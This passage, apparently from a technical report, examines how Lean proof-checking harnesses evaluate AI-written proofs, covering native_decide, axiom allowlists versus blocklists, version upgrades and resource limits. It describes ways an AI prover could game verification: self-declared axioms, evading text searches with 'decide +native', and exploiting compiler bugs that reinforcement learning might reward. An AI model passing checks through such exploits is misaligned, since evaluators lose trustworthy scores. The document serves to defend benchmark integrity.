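  decide
```

`List.range 10` is the list of numbers from 0 to 9, `n * n % 10` is the last digit of *n*², and `all` returns `true` if every number in the list passes the test.

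The tactic `decide` works on propositions for which Lean has a decision procedure, a program that returns either a proof of the proposition or a proof of its negation. The tactic builds a proof term which claims that the procedure gives a positive answer. The kernel checks this claim by doing the calculation itself. It unfolds the definitions of `range`, `all` and the arithmetic operations, and simplifies the expression until only `true` remains. `#print axioms squares` then prints:

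```
'squares' does not depend on any axioms
```

The kernel is slow at this work because it manipulates expressions step by step instead of running machine code. In Voss's thread *Trusting native_decide* (2025), Mario Carneiro described the kernel's evaluation algorithm as hardly optimized. Arithmetic on natural numbers is an exception, because the kernel uses GMP, a fast library for large numbers, to do it. If a user defined an identical copy of the natural numbers under another name, the kernel would count one unit at a time, and the same calculation would become extremely slow.

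Replacing `decide` with `native_decide` moves the calculation to compiled code. In Rothgang's thread *Linter for native_decide* (2025), Kyle Miller described how this worked at the time:

1. Lean defines an auxiliary Boolean constant, whose value is the answer of the decision procedure.
2. Lean states an auxiliary lemma, which derives the original theorem from an axiom called `Lean.ofReduceBool`.
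3. While checking the lemma, the kernel has the constant evaluated outside its own rules. If the answer is `true`, the kernel accepts the lemma, and Lean uses it as the proof.

The axiom has this form:

```lean
axiom Lean.ofReduceBool (a b : Bool)
    (h : Lean.reduceBool a = b) : a = b
```

Here `Lean.reduceBool a` stands for the result Lean gets by running `a` as a program. The axiom therefore lets a proof use a program's output as a mathematical fact. In spring 2025, `#print axioms` would have listed `Lean.ofReduceBool` for the `native_decide` version of `squares`. Later versions of Lean also listed `Lean.trustCompiler`.

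Miller pointed out that `native_decide` always uses the axiom, without first trying to prove the result without it. The axiom's presence therefore does not mean the calculation was too large for the kernel. If proved with `native_decide`, `squares` would depend on the axiom even though the kernel can easily check all ten cases.

### One axiom for each computation

Lean 4.29.0, released on 27 March 2026, replaced this mechanism. The release notes from Lean (2026) confirm that `native_decide` and `bv_decide`, another tactic that runs compiled code, now create one axiom for each computation. `#print axioms` no longer shows `Lean.trustCompiler` for these proofs but lists automatically generated names instead. For `squares`, the output changes roughly as follows:

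```
Before: 'squares' depends on axioms: [Lean.ofReduceBool, Lean.trustCompiler]
After:  'squares' depends on axioms: [squares._native.native_decide.ax_1_1]
```

Joachim Breitner, who made the change, explained it in *Heads up* (2026), a thread on the Lean community's chat server. The kernel used to call the compiler during the check, but the tactic now runs the computation before the kernel is involved. According to Lean's documentation, the underlying function, `nativeEqTrue`, compiles and runs a Boolean value, checks that the answer is `true`, and adds an axiom asserting that this particular value equals `true`.

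This makes the assumptions easier to inspect. `Lean.ofReduceBool` covered every possible computation, so its appearance in a list didn't show what a proof had computed. Each new axiom states a single claim, and a user can click its name in the editor to find the tactic that added it. Somebody who doubts the claim can try to prove it separately.

Replaying the compiled declarations does not test the claim, because the kernel accepts axioms without proof and a replay tool can process the whole proof without repeating the computation. A reader can find out that the proof depends on such an axiom only by checking its list of axioms.

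### What joins the trusted base

A rule that permits `native_decide` extends the trusted base beyond the compiler itself. The code that supports compiled programs while they run also has to work correctly, and so does any function whose compiled version differs from its mathematical definition. Lean programmers can substitute a different version in three ways:

- `@[csimp]` tells the compiler to replace one function with another, on the strength of a theorem that the two are equal.
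- `@[implemented_by]` makes the same kind of replacement without requiring a theorem.
- `@[extern]` replaces a Lean function with code from outside Lean, usually written in C.

These substitutions are useful when a definition that is convenient in proofs is too slow to run. A programmer can supply a fast version for execution, while the kernel uses only the original definition.

Carneiro objected in his thread *ofReduceBool and all that* (2025) that `Lean.ofReduceBool` covered all three kinds of replacement without recording which ones a proof had used. Anyone who accepts the axiom therefore trusts the compiler and an open-ended set of additions to it. In his view, this made the axiom useful only for confirming that a proof does not use it.

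Carneiro illustrated the problem with a file that introduced a false replacement, used it to prove a contradiction, and then made that contradiction available as `bv_decide`. The final theorem was `False`, but `#print axioms` listed only `Lean.ofReduceBool`, as it would for a legitimate use of the tactic. Neither printing the definitions involved nor his checks for leftover replacements showed anything unusual. Carneiro explained in Voss's thread that the saved file contains the compiled result but no record of how the compiler reached it. If a rule permits the axiom, examining the finished file may therefore not be enough to distinguish legitimate proofs from ones like this.

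### How compiled code can prove a contradiction

Every known contradiction of this kind arises because the kernel and a compiled program give different values for the same expression. Suppose the definition of a function *f* gives *f*(0) = 0, but the compiled version returns 1. The kernel can prove *f*(0) = 0 from the definition, and `native_decide` can prove *f*(0) = 1 by running the program, so together they prove 0 = 1.

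Participants in Rute's thread *Using `native_decide` to prove False?* (2025) collected several sources of such disagreements. The compiler may translate a definition incorrectly, or a replacement function may behave differently from the original in unusual cases. Functions that interact with the outside world cause a subtler problem, because Lean's logic treats the state of the world as an ordinary value that a proof can keep and reuse, while the running program cannot return to an earlier state. The same expression can then have one value in the logic and another when it runs.

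Jason Rute found the examples based on the outside world the most interesting, because a proof could use them inside a single theorem with only ordinary tactics. They needed no new axiom and no replacement function written by the prover. If a harness allowed `native_decide`, it would not have stopped them by limiting the model to the proof script, with no definitions before the theorem.

By July 2025 Rute thought a new version of Lean had fixed this weakness. Robin Arnez replied that the compiler had only become better at simplifying that example, and that his own version of the example still worked. Cameron Zwarich, who was preparing a proper fix, wanted to fix all the known problems, prioritizing those a model might find during reinforcement learning. Rute expected faulty replacement functions to be the most likely real cases, and said developers already fixed these as soon as somebody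 found them.

There is little sign that published provers have exploited any of this. In GasStationManager's thread *Automated verification of native_decide* (2025), the developer of SafeVerify described most uses of `native_decide` in AI-written proofs as benign, typically small calculations for base cases. But the `apply?` episode shows how reinforcement learning can reinforce an exploit that a model finds by accident, and a harness that accepts `native_decide` gives a model many more places to find one.

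### Arguments for allowing `native_decide`

The main argument for `native_decide` is speed. Henrik Böving said in GasStationManager's thread that running a Lean program as compiled code can be several orders of magnitude faster than evaluating the same program in the kernel. Some true statements that reduce to a finite calculation are therefore practical to prove only with `native_decide`, unless someone finds a cleverer proof.

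Daniel Weber's thread *Large-ish computation without Lean.ofReduceBool* (2024) gives an example. Weber wanted to prove that every run of up to 16 consecutive integers contains one that has no common factor with any of the others. There are infinitely many such runs, but whether small primes divide the numbers in a run depends only on where it starts relative to multiples of those primes. Weber showed that checking starting points below the product of the relevant primes is enough. For the longest runs this product is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 30,030, and his statement covers about 96,000 cases across all lengths. One line using `native_decide` was enough to prove them all. Weber then looked for a proof without the `Lean.ofReduceBool` axiom, which requires either a more efficient calculation or more mathematics.

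A ban counts such a proof as a failure, although the theorem is true and few people would doubt the calculation. Kevin Buzzard compared `native_decide` to Python, which people trust to calculate accurately although nobody has formally verified it. Böving considered it perfectly fine to run a decision procedure this way if no third party can insert code into the part that runs. That condition is hard to meet in a prover evaluation, because the model writes the proof script and may also choose the program that `native_decide` runs.

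The same question arose over CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems, many of which are counting problems. Participants in GasStationManager's thread *A more robust RL pipeline?* (2025) discussed Kimina-Prover's miniF2F proofs that use `native_decide`. Justin Asher recalled that Rute had raised a similar point about CombiBench, and said the tactic seemed fairly common in Kimina models. GasStationManager was undecided about what to do, but felt more comfortable with the tactic after he examined one of the miniF2F proofs with OpenAI's o3 model and found that the tactic only counted the members of a small set in it. He suggested that a group could reasonably permit `native_decide` if it decided to do so before training and knew the risks.

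### Arguments for banning it

The main argument for a ban is that it keeps the compiler, a much larger program than the kernel, out of the trusted base. The mathematician Thomas Bloom asked in GasStationManager's thread on verification whether `native_decide` undermined "the entire point of Lean". Kim Morrison replied that `#print axioms` shows whether a proof uses `native_decide` and that Mathlib does not allow it.

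A ban also keeps the score closer to what many readers think it measures. If a problem asks for the number of solutions below some bound, a compiled program may try every candidate, while the intended proof shows why the solutions have a certain form. Both establish the formal statement, but comparing a prover that is allowed to search by brute force with one that must work within the kernel's limits gives little evidence about which is better at mathematics.

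The distinction is imperfect because `decide` and similar tactics also allow brute force. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that `decide` can make a problem trivial when the formal statement is too concrete. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved one miniF2F problem, that exactly 11 numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors, without compiled code, but checking the proof took so much calculation that it strained the machine's memory. The short argument is that these numbers are the squares of the 11 primes up to 31. Banning `native_decide` does not force a prover to find that argument, but it makes brute force computationally demanding.

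Banning `native_decide` appears to cause little difficulty for the small calculations common in AI-written proofs. GasStationManager built an agent on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, that replaces each use of `native_decide` in a file with a proof the kernel can check. He tried it on solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad by Harmonic's prover Aristotle, and on a few of Kimina-Prover's miniF2F solutions. All the attempts eventually succeeded, although some took much longer than others. The test was small and informal, but it suggests that models often choose `native_decide` out of convenience rather than necessity. Morrison wanted AI developers to disable the tactic by default and hoped that new automation would soon cover these cases.

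Researchers have also discussed making compiled computation trustworthy enough to accept. Niels Voss estimated that formally verifying Lean's compiler might cost tens of millions of dollars. Böving later said that the Lean developers did not want to maintain such a proof, which they would have to repair after every change to the compiler, and thought a separate trusted engine for computation more realistic. Rute preferred to reduce the need for `native_decide`, either with a faster tactic whose results the kernel can check or with kernel improvements that have been proved correct.

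Making the kernel faster also carries risks. Carneiro noted that the kernel's list of built-in operations had steadily grown, and that these additions had introduced two soundness bugs. A more recent bug, in July 2026, involved the kernel's handling of nested inductive types, a way of defining data structures inside other data structures. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance, that contained no `sorry` but exploited this bug. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report. Banning `native_decide` greatly reduces the code that has to be correct, but the remaining code can still contain bugs.

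### Other ways to reach the compiler

A harness cannot reliably enforce a ban on `native_decide` by searching the proof text for that name. Miller mentioned that `decide +native` and a longer form that sets an option inside `decide` do the same thing. A script can also call the underlying functions directly or define a new tactic that does so. Rute concluded from one such example that a text search for particular tactics was the wrong approach. Checking the axioms catches all these forms, because each adds an axiom to those the proof depends on.

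The most important other tactic that depends on compiled code is `bv_decide`, which Lean (2024) introduced in version 4.12.0. It proves statements about Boolean values and bitvectors, which are fixed-length strings of zeros and ones. The tactic translates the negation of the goal into a logical formula and gives it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true. If the solver finds that none exist, the goal holds.

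`bv_decide` has the solver produce a certificate with its answer, and a checker written in Lean verifies that the certificate rules out every possibility. Lean runs this checker as compiled code, so the proof depends on the compiler but not on the solver. Böving explained in Carneiro's thread that the compiled program must also repeat the translation from bitvectors to logic, to show that the formula matches the original goal. The translation can involve hundreds of thousands of entries in a data structure that the kernel handles badly, and certificates can reach hundreds of megabytes or more.

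Carneiro suspected that `bv_decide` used compiled code more often than necessary, since the kernel could check small certificates itself. Böving replied that almost all practical examples were too large for this, and that the tactic already solves the simplest goals during preprocessing, without the axiom. A ban on compiled code would hardly affect competition mathematics, where bitvectors rarely appear, but it could exclude the standard tool for bitvector problems from benchmarks of software and hardware verification.

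Böving and Carneiro also disagreed about whether the two tactics deserve equal suspicion. The code that `bv_decide` runs comes with Lean, so somebody can review it, while `native_decide` may run code that the user has just written, which is an argument for permitting `bv_decide` and banning `native_decide`. Before Lean 4.29, a harness that checked only axiom names could not apply such a rule, because both tactics relied on the same axiom.

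### Allowlists and blocklists

A harness can check axioms with a blocklist, which rejects proofs that use any axiom on the list, or an allowlist, which accepts only proofs whose axioms are all on the list. The two methods often give the same results, since almost every accepted proof depends on the standard axioms and almost every rejected one on `sorryAx` or `Lean.ofReduceBool`. But if a proof uses the standard axioms plus one that is on neither list, the blocklist accepts it and the allowlist rejects it.

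Lean 4.29 introduced many new axiom names that existing blocklists may not cover. In Lean 4.28, a harness that blocks `sorryAx`, `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler` rejects the `native_decide` version of `squares`. After an upgrade to Lean 4.29, the same proof depends on `squares._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`, which is not on the blocklist, so the harness accepts it without an error, even though the acceptance rule has not changed.

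The table shows how common rules treat proofs that depend on compiled code or on an axiom that the prover has declared itself.

| Rule | `native_decide` before Lean 4.29 | `native_decide` from Lean 4.29 | Axiom declared by the prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist with `sorryAx` and the two old compiler axioms | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| Allowlist with the three standard axioms | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
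| Allowlist with the standard axioms and the two old compiler axioms | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Text search for `sorry` and `native_decide` | Rejected, but `decide +native` passes | Rejected, but `decide +native` passes | Accepted |

The upgrade can also cause false rejection. If a group deliberately permits compiled code by adding the old names to an allowlist, all its `native_decide` proofs will fail the check in Lean 4.29. The compiler-trusting rule that Yang and colleagues applied to Kimina-Prover's proofs would need new names to give the same result in that version. If a group instead tried to apply their stricter rule with a blocklist, a routine upgrade would restore every removed proof that still compiled, raising its prover's score.

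One fix is to recognize the new axioms by the common part of their names, such as `_native.native_decide`. This is safe for rejecting proofs, as long as the harness also rejects other unknown axioms, but risky for accepting them, because a submission can declare an axiom under any name, including one that resembles an automatically generated name. When Carneiro suggested a separate axiom for `bv_decide` in 2025, Böving similarly pointed out that anybody else could use it too. Carneiro agreed that a separate name would help only if the proof's author was honest.

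A harness that permits compiled code therefore has to confirm that each computation ran and gave the stated answer, or at least prevent the submission from declaring its own axioms. AXLE, Axiom Math's proof-checking service, has an option, off by default, that permits the axioms `bv_decide` generates in Lean 4.29.0 and later. The new axiom names let a rule treat `bv_decide` differently from `native_decide`, as this option does.

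An allowlist check also has to handle proofs that use no axioms. For the `decide` version of `squares`, Lean prints that the theorem does not depend on any axioms and gives no bracketed list. A harness that requires a list would reject this proof, even though the proof relies on fewer assumptions than ordinary mathematics.

### Axioms added by a prover

The simplest way to prove a difficult theorem is to declare it as an axiom and cite it:

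```lean
axiom helper (a b : ℝ) (h : a^2 + b^2 = 2) : a * b ≤ 1

theorem solution (a b : ℝ) (h : a^2 + b^2 = 2) : a * b ≤ 1 :=
  helper a b h
```

Lean accepts this file without errors or warnings, so a harness that relies on Lean's messages would count the problem as solved. `#print axioms solution` lists `helper`, which an allowlist rejects and a blocklist accepts.

agenticsnz, a project with a library of machine-checked theorems, tested its defences by having nine AI agents each try to add a false or unproven theorem. A build that treated warnings as failures stopped the various forms of `sorry`, but only an allowlist check of the axioms stopped the submissions that used `native_decide` or declared a new axiom.

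A prover may take a known theorem that Mathlib does not contain, state it as an axiom and build a correct argument on it. This is not necessarily cheating, and a mathematician might find the result useful, but the prover has not proved the benchmark problem from the library that the other provers had to use. The harness also cannot check whether the axiom is true, and the model may have left out a condition that the theorem needs.

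### Axioms already in benchmark files

An axiom can also come from the benchmark. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five benchmarks and recorded 199 findings of problematic axioms, all in ProverBench, a collection of 325 problems that DeepSeek released with DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

The checker looks for uses of `axiom` or `sorry` in proofs and can report more than one finding per problem, so the 199 findings may affect fewer than 199 problems. It evidently does not count the ordinary `sorry` at the end of a benchmark statement, or the other benchmarks would have had hundreds of findings too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the category "unsound axiom", but even a true axiom can spoil a benchmark if it states the conclusion of the problem. Their count covers the benchmark's files and does not show how many published proofs took advantage of these axioms.

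Axioms often enter a problem file as a way to describe its setting. Suppose a problem concerns an unspecified function *f* on the natural numbers that satisfies *f*(*m* + *n*) = *f*(*m*) + *f*(*n*), and asks for a proof that *f*(0) = 0. Somebody new to Lean might write:

```lean
axiom f : ℕ → ℕ
axiom f_add : ∀ m n, f (m + n) = f m + f n

theorem target : f 0 = 0 := by
  sorry
```

Every correct proof of `target` depends on the axioms `f` and `f_add`. A harness that permits only the standard axioms will reject all of these proofs, making the problem impossible. A blocklist accepts them but would also accept a proof that uses an axiom the prover added. The score on such a problem therefore depends almost entirely on the rule.

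The usual form avoids this by making the function and its property part of the theorem:

```lean
theorem target (f : ℕ → ℕ)
    (hf : ∀ m n, f (m + n) = f m + f n) : f 0 = 0 := by
  sorry
```

Now a proof needs no additional axiom. A mistake in the hypothesis also affects only this theorem, whereas a false axiom makes every statement provable in its own file and in files that import it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend banning axioms from problem files and the modules they import.

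AXLE offers a compromise for benchmarks that already contain axioms, also off by default. A submission may use the axioms declared in the official statement if it declares each one again with the same name, type and universe parameters. This allows no added axioms beyond the benchmark's own, but it does not help if those axioms already contain the answer.

### The same calculation in Rocq and Isabelle

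Lean's treatment of compiled code is a design choice that other proof assistants have made differently. Rocq (formerly Coq) has a logic similar to Lean's. When a user ends an unfinished proof with `Admitted`, Rocq adds the statement itself as an axiom. The command `Print Assumptions` lists the axioms a theorem depends on, much like Lean's `#print axioms`, but Rocq has no single counterpart of Lean's `sorryAx` because each admitted lemma appears under its own name. A blocklist of fixed names therefore cannot detect unfinished proofs in Rocq, and Lean 4.29 creates the same problem for compiled computation.

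Rocq also offers fast evaluation as part of its kernel. The tactic `vm_compute` translates an expression into instructions for a virtual machine, a program that runs them efficiently, while `native_compute` compiles the expression to machine code through the OCaml compiler. The kernel can use the same methods when it checks the finished proof, to confirm that two expressions have the same value. Neither method adds an axiom. If a Rocq user proved the fact about last digits with `native_compute`, `Print Assumptions` would report no further assumptions, even though the proof's correctness depends on that compiler.

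Isabelle's kernel normally constructs each theorem by applying basic rules of logic, but it also permits oracles, which are procedures that can produce a theorem without such a derivation. Isabelle marks every theorem that depends on an oracle, and the command `thm_oracles` lists the oracles involved. The placeholder `sorry` and the proof method `eval` both rely on oracles. `eval` translates a statement into a program, runs it and accepts the answer. The slower method `code_simp` performs a similar evaluation by logical steps that the kernel checks, so it needs no oracle.

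| | Lean | Rocq | Isabelle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished proof | `sorry`, recorded as `sorryAx` | `Admitted`, recorded as an axiom with the theorem's name | `sorry`, recorded as an oracle |
| Command that lists assumptions | `#print axioms` | `Print Assumptions` | `thm_oracles`, for oracles |
| Evaluation without compiled code | `decide` | `vm_compute`, on a virtual machine | `code_simp` |
| Evaluation with compiled code | `native_decide` | `native_compute` | `eval` |
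| Record left by compiled code | An axiom | None | An oracle |

A rule that permits no extra axioms excludes compiled calculations in Lean but admits them in Rocq. In Isabelle, the result depends on whether the rule also covers oracles, which are not axioms in the usual sense. A benchmark with versions for all three systems, such as PutnamBench, would have to define its policy on compiled code separately for each system to make scores comparable across them.

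Inconsistent axioms can cause problems in any of these systems. In Jiang's thread on DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Rute recalled that researchers working on Graph2Tac, a neural prover for Rocq that he helped develop, had found an axiom of `False` that they had not checked for. Rute considered this much less remarkable than the `apply?` fault, since an ordinary check of assumptions would have exposed it. But a fixed allowlist is harder to apply in Rocq, where projects routinely assume different axioms for classical reasoning or for the equality of functions. An evaluation that covers many Rocq projects could instead allow each theorem only the axioms that its existing proof uses.

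## Software versions and resource limits

Lean 4.29 renamed axioms, and this changed which proofs some harnesses accept. Most upgrades affect scores more directly, because some proof scripts no longer compile in the new version. A proof can also fail because the computer checking it runs out of time or memory. The harness records a failure in each case, even if the mathematics is correct.

A project that uses Mathlib must run the exact Lean version that its copy of Mathlib requires, so upgrading one normally means upgrading both. Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026), who present a system for shortening Lean proofs in *Lean Refactor*, report that new versions appear almost every week and often rename declarations.

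### How an upgrade breaks a proof script

Lean reruns a proof script each time it checks the file. The script refers to lemmas by name and depends on what each tactic does, so if a lemma or tactic changes, the same script can produce a different proof term or none.

Renamed lemmas are the simplest case. *Ax-Prover* (Breen, Del Tredici et al., 2026) reports that DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released on 30 April 2025, used the lemma `sqrt_eq_iff_sq_eq`. Mathlib had deprecated that name on 3 March in favour of `sqrt_eq_iff_eq_sq`. A deprecated name usually keeps working for some months, with a warning. Once Mathlib removes it, Lean reports an unknown identifier, although the fact is still in the library under its new name.

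Changes to tactics are harder to predict. The tactic `simp` simplifies a goal using a large collection of lemmas, which Mathlib's developers keep adding to. After an upgrade, `simp` may leave a slightly different goal, and the next line of the script may no longer work. Even an improvement can break a proof, because if the new `simp` finishes the goal by itself, the next tactic has nothing left to prove and Lean reports an error.

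The notation changes too. Older versions of Mathlib write a sum over the numbers from 1 to 10 with the word `in`, and newer ones use the symbol for set membership:

```lean
∑ i in Finset.Icc 1 10, i    -- older
∑ i ∈ Finset.Icc 1 10, i     -- newer
```

*FormalRx* (2026) generated 70,832 deliberately faulty statements from benchmarks and Mathlib and tried to compile them in Lean 4.24.0. Only 56,673 (80.0%) compiled. The two main causes of failure were clashes between statements taken from Mathlib and the originals already in the library, and differences between software versions. In one version-related failure, a problem from the FormalMATH benchmark uses `Complex.abs z` for the absolute value of a complex number, which newer versions write as `‖z‖`, so the statement fails to compile before any prover is run.

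Changes in precedence, the rules for grouping an expression without brackets, can be more serious. A similar change in arithmetic would make 2 + 3 × 4 equal 20 instead of 14. Usually the regrouped expression is invalid and the file fails to compile. But if it still compiles, the theorem may have a new meaning even though nobody has edited it.

Benchmark maintainers sometimes rewrite statements to suit a newer library. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give an example from ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate textbook problems. One problem concerns perfect sets, which are closed sets that equal their own set of cluster points. Mathlib had no definition of them at first, so the original statement spelled out both conditions. A later version uses Mathlib's `Perfect`. A mathematician would treat the two statements as the same, but a script for one does not prove the other until somebody proves that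 the definitions agree. The later version may also be easier to prove, because Mathlib has many ready-made lemmas about `Perfect`.

### Broken scripts and invalid proofs

A script that breaks after an upgrade is not evidence against the original proof. If the Lean 4.9.0 kernel accepted the proof term, and the term used only the standard axioms, the theorem follows from the definitions in the version of Mathlib used, even if a lemma is later renamed. The only exception is a proof that relied on a bug in the old kernel.

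Some proofs fail because they are invalid, not because the Lean version changed. DeepSeek's `apply?` proofs did not establish their theorems in any version, but Lean 4.9.0 did not report this.

Rechecking a proof in a newer version cannot by itself distinguish an invalid proof from a valid one whose script no longer works, because both fail. The reliable test is to apply a stricter check in the version in which the developers produced the proof, confirming that the theorem exists, has the right statement and depends only on permitted axioms. If the proof passes this test but fails in a later version, its script has broken. A harness that rejects it does so falsely if the aim is to count valid proofs, but not if the rule requires scripts that work in the current library.

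### The replay of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proofs

The best-documented case comes from the checks that followed the `apply?` discovery. On 2 May 2025, a user named RexWang reported in Jiang's thread that 438 of DeepSeek's 439 published miniF2F proofs passed an axiom check in Lean 4.9.0. The exception was the `apply?` proof.

RexWang then ran the collection in Lean 4.19.0, the latest stable version, and counted 73 rejections. Seven of these proofs passed with a higher `maxRecDepth`, the option that limits how deeply Lean's procedures may call themselves. That leaves 66 failures, or about 15% of the collection. RexWang did not say whether the 73 include the `apply?` proof, which the newer version should reject anyway.

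Most of the failures came from renamed theorems, which produced errors about unknown constants or identifiers. RexWang also listed these causes, without giving a count for each:

- changes in precedence and in the grouping of repeated operators
- failures of tactics such as `norm_cast`, which handles conversions between kinds of numbers
- stack overflows, in which Lean runs out of the memory reserved for nested calls

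None of these causes shows that a theorem was unproved, so the replay is weak evidence about whether DeepSeek's results are valid. RexWang concluded that upgrading did not help much with these proofs.

The 73 failures can't be subtracted directly from DeepSeek's test score because they cover both halves of miniF2F, and RexWang did not report how many were in each. The score would stay at 88.9% if none of the failures were in the test half, fall to about 74% if half were, and fall to 59.0% if all were.

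Even with a split figure, the replay gives only a lower bound on the score that DeepSeek's prover would have earned in Lean 4.19.0 with the same attempts. DeepSeek released one proof per problem, but its prover had made up to 8,192 attempts at each, and another attempt might have passed in the newer version. The replay also leaves out problems that the prover failed in Lean 4.9.0 but might have solved with newer tactics.

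### How long proof scripts last

Lu and colleagues followed proofs over a longer period, starting with three sets of proofs of the same 194 miniF2F theorems, all valid in Lean 4.19.0. One set contained long original proofs, another contained versions shortened by an earlier system, ProofOptimizer, and the third contained versions shortened by Lean Refactor. The table shows how many proofs still compiled in later Lean releases without repair.

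| Lean version | Original proofs | ProofOptimizer | Lean Refactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.20.1 | 194 | 194 | 194 |
| 4.22.0 | 187 | 188 | 189 |
| 4.26.0 | 141 | 162 | 168 |
| 4.29.0 | 140 | 161 | 166 |

Of the 54 original proofs that failed by Lean 4.29.0, 46 failed between 4.22.0 and 4.26.0. A difference of one or two versions may therefore change a score greatly or not at all, depending on the versions.

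The table also shows that an upgrade can create a gap between provers. In Lean 4.19.0 the three sets would earn identical scores. In Lean 4.29.0 the Lean Refactor set would lead the originals by 26 theorems, or 13.4 percentage points, although all three sets had proved the same theorems. The advantage comes from the style of the proofs, and it does not carry over to PutnamBench, where both sets of shortened proofs survived less well than the originals. A standard discount therefore cannot correct old scores for version changes.

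### Excluded problems and denominators

The Lean version also determines which problems a prover can attempt. Ren and colleagues left out the nine PutnamBench problems that did not work in Lean 4.9.0. They also left out 23 of the 100 problems in CombiBench, some because they were incompatible with that version and others because they contained more than one `sorry`. DeepSeek's prover solved 12 of the remaining 77 CombiBench problems.

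Ren and colleagues nevertheless reported the result as 12 out of 100, which cautiously counts the excluded problems as failures. Reporting 12 out of 77 would raise the score from 12.0% to 15.6%, but that score would not be comparable with the 7 out of 100 listed for Kimina-Prover. A fair comparison would require knowing how many of Kimina-Prover's seven solutions were among the 77 problems.

DeepSeek tested its models on a version of PutnamBench with 658 problems. The best earlier score in its comparison, eight solutions by Self-play Theorem Prover (STP), came from a paper that used a version with 644. The difference in size cannot explain the lead of DeepSeek's large model, which solved 49, because STP would have reached only 22 even if it had solved all 14 additional problems. But DeepSeek's small model solved only 11 when it reasoned first, and a few easy problems among the additions could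 account for its lead of three.

PutnamBench has kept changing since. Vamshi and Yang counted 659 problems, Breen and colleagues counted 660, and the current total is 672. Breen and colleagues compare their agent, Ax-Prover, with scores from the public leaderboard, but the percentages in their table do not all use the same total. Ax-Prover's 92 solutions appear as 14%, which fits 660 problems. Hilbert's 462 appear as 72%, which fits the older total of 644, but would be 70% of 660. Two percentage points hardly matter in that comparison, but they could reverse the order of two closely matched provers. The number of solved problems is safer to quote than the percentage, provided the list of problems is also available.

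### Time, memory and recursion limits

Some checks would take hours, and a few would never finish, so every harness needs limits. A proof that exceeds them may be perfectly valid, so changing a limit can change a score without any change in the proofs. The limits work in different ways:

| Limit | What it restricts | Depends on the machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Seconds from the start of a check to the end | Yes |
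| Memory | RAM available to the check | Yes |
| Heartbeats | Work that Lean does on one declaration | No |
| Recursion depth | Nested calls inside Lean | No |
| Stack size | Memory reserved for nested calls | Yes |

A limit in seconds is easy to understand, but its results are hard to reproduce because a proof that passes on a fast computer may time out on a slow or busy one. Ye and colleagues rechecked proofs released with Goedel-Prover, running each in a fresh process with a limit of 300 seconds. A fresh process keeps one check from using up memory that the next one needs, but how much checking can finish in 300 seconds still depends on the hardware.

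Lean measures work in heartbeats, which are based on the number of small memory allocations, and stops at a default limit of 200,000 heartbeats. The same file in the same version should therefore stop at the same point on any computer. The count can change after an upgrade because the tactics may do more or less work.

A file can also change its own heartbeat limit. DeepSeek's published proofs begin with the line `set_option maxHeartbeats 0`, which removes the limit. Deming Xu disabled this line in one file and later compiled the whole collection in a release candidate of Lean 4.9.0. The proof in that file failed because `simp` reached the default limit. A harness that replaces a submission's opening lines with its own would reject the proof in the same way, while one that keeps them lets the prover set its own limit.

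### The proof that needed 17.8 GB

The effect of a memory limit is clearest in `mathd_numbertheory_221`, the miniF2F problem about numbers below 1,000 with three divisors. DeepSeek's proof uses `rfl`, a tactic that proves an equation by having Lean evaluate both sides and check that they match, so the kernel has to do the whole calculation. RexWang found that the check took minutes and used about 17.8 GB of memory.

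Xu tried the proof on a laptop with 16 GB of memory, where it used all the memory and did not finish. The proof belongs to the validation half, so a harness with a 16 GB limit would have lowered the validation score by 0.41 percentage points, the same amount by which the invalid `apply?` proof had raised it.

When Xu ran `#print axioms` on all 439 proofs, two failed with the same Lean error, "unknown constant". One theorem was missing because its proof was invalid, and the other because the computer had run out of memory. A harness that records only pass or fail would treat these failures alike. If it also recorded timeouts and memory failures, researchers could repeat those checks on a larger machine.

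RexWang reported that the same problem ran quickly and used little memory in Lean 4.19.0 with the REPL's tactic mode. Lean may have improved, but the mode differed as well as the version. Until recently, tactic mode skipped the kernel check, which is the part of this proof that takes the most time and memory.

Proof length is a poor guide to whether a proof will meet such limits. Lu and colleagues found only a weak correlation between length and compilation time, because one short line can call a very slow tactic. When their system edited miniF2F proofs only to shorten them, compilation time fell by an average of 1.46 seconds per proof, but a few proofs became many times slower, and the average relative change was a doubling. Under a tight time limit, some of the shortened proofs could fail where the originals had passed.

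For agents, the limit on a check is hard to separate from the prover's budget. Breen and colleagues gave Ax-Prover 25 minutes and at most 200 language model calls per problem on three of their four benchmarks. The agent compiles its work repeatedly, so slow checks leave it less time to look for a proof. For PutnamBench, they removed the time limit, doubled the maximum number of calls and used a newer language model. Because all three changed together, their results cannot show the effect of the time limit alone.

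### Provers tested again in another version

The replay suggests that a newer version of Lean could lower a prover's score by many points, but scores changed less in tests where the prover wrote new proofs. Vamshi and Yang ran several provers in Lean 4.15.0 with a Mathlib version from January 2025. With 32 attempts per problem, the small DeepSeek-Prover-V2 model scored 75.2% on the test half of miniF2F, compared with 75.6% in DeepSeek's own test in Lean 4.9.0. A small version of Kimina-Prover scored 62.8%, compared with a published 63.1%. Both differences amount to less than one problem and are within the variation between repeated runs.

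The small DeepSeek model's PutnamBench results also matched. After Vamshi and Yang removed proofs that depended on `sorryAx`, it had solved 9 problems with 32 attempts and 10 with 128, the same numbers DeepSeek had reported for the model when it reasoned first. The 8-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 matched less closely, scoring 82.4% on miniF2F compared with the 84.6% its developers had published. Prompts, sampling settings and the edition of miniF2F can all contribute to a gap like this, so it does not measure the effect of the software version.

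Two differences probably explain why these losses are smaller than those in the replay. Lean 4.15.0 is closer to 4.9.0 than 4.19.0 is, so fewer names had changed. The models also had 32 attempts at each problem, whereas the replay used one fixed script per problem. A model that uses an outdated lemma in one attempt may avoid it in another.

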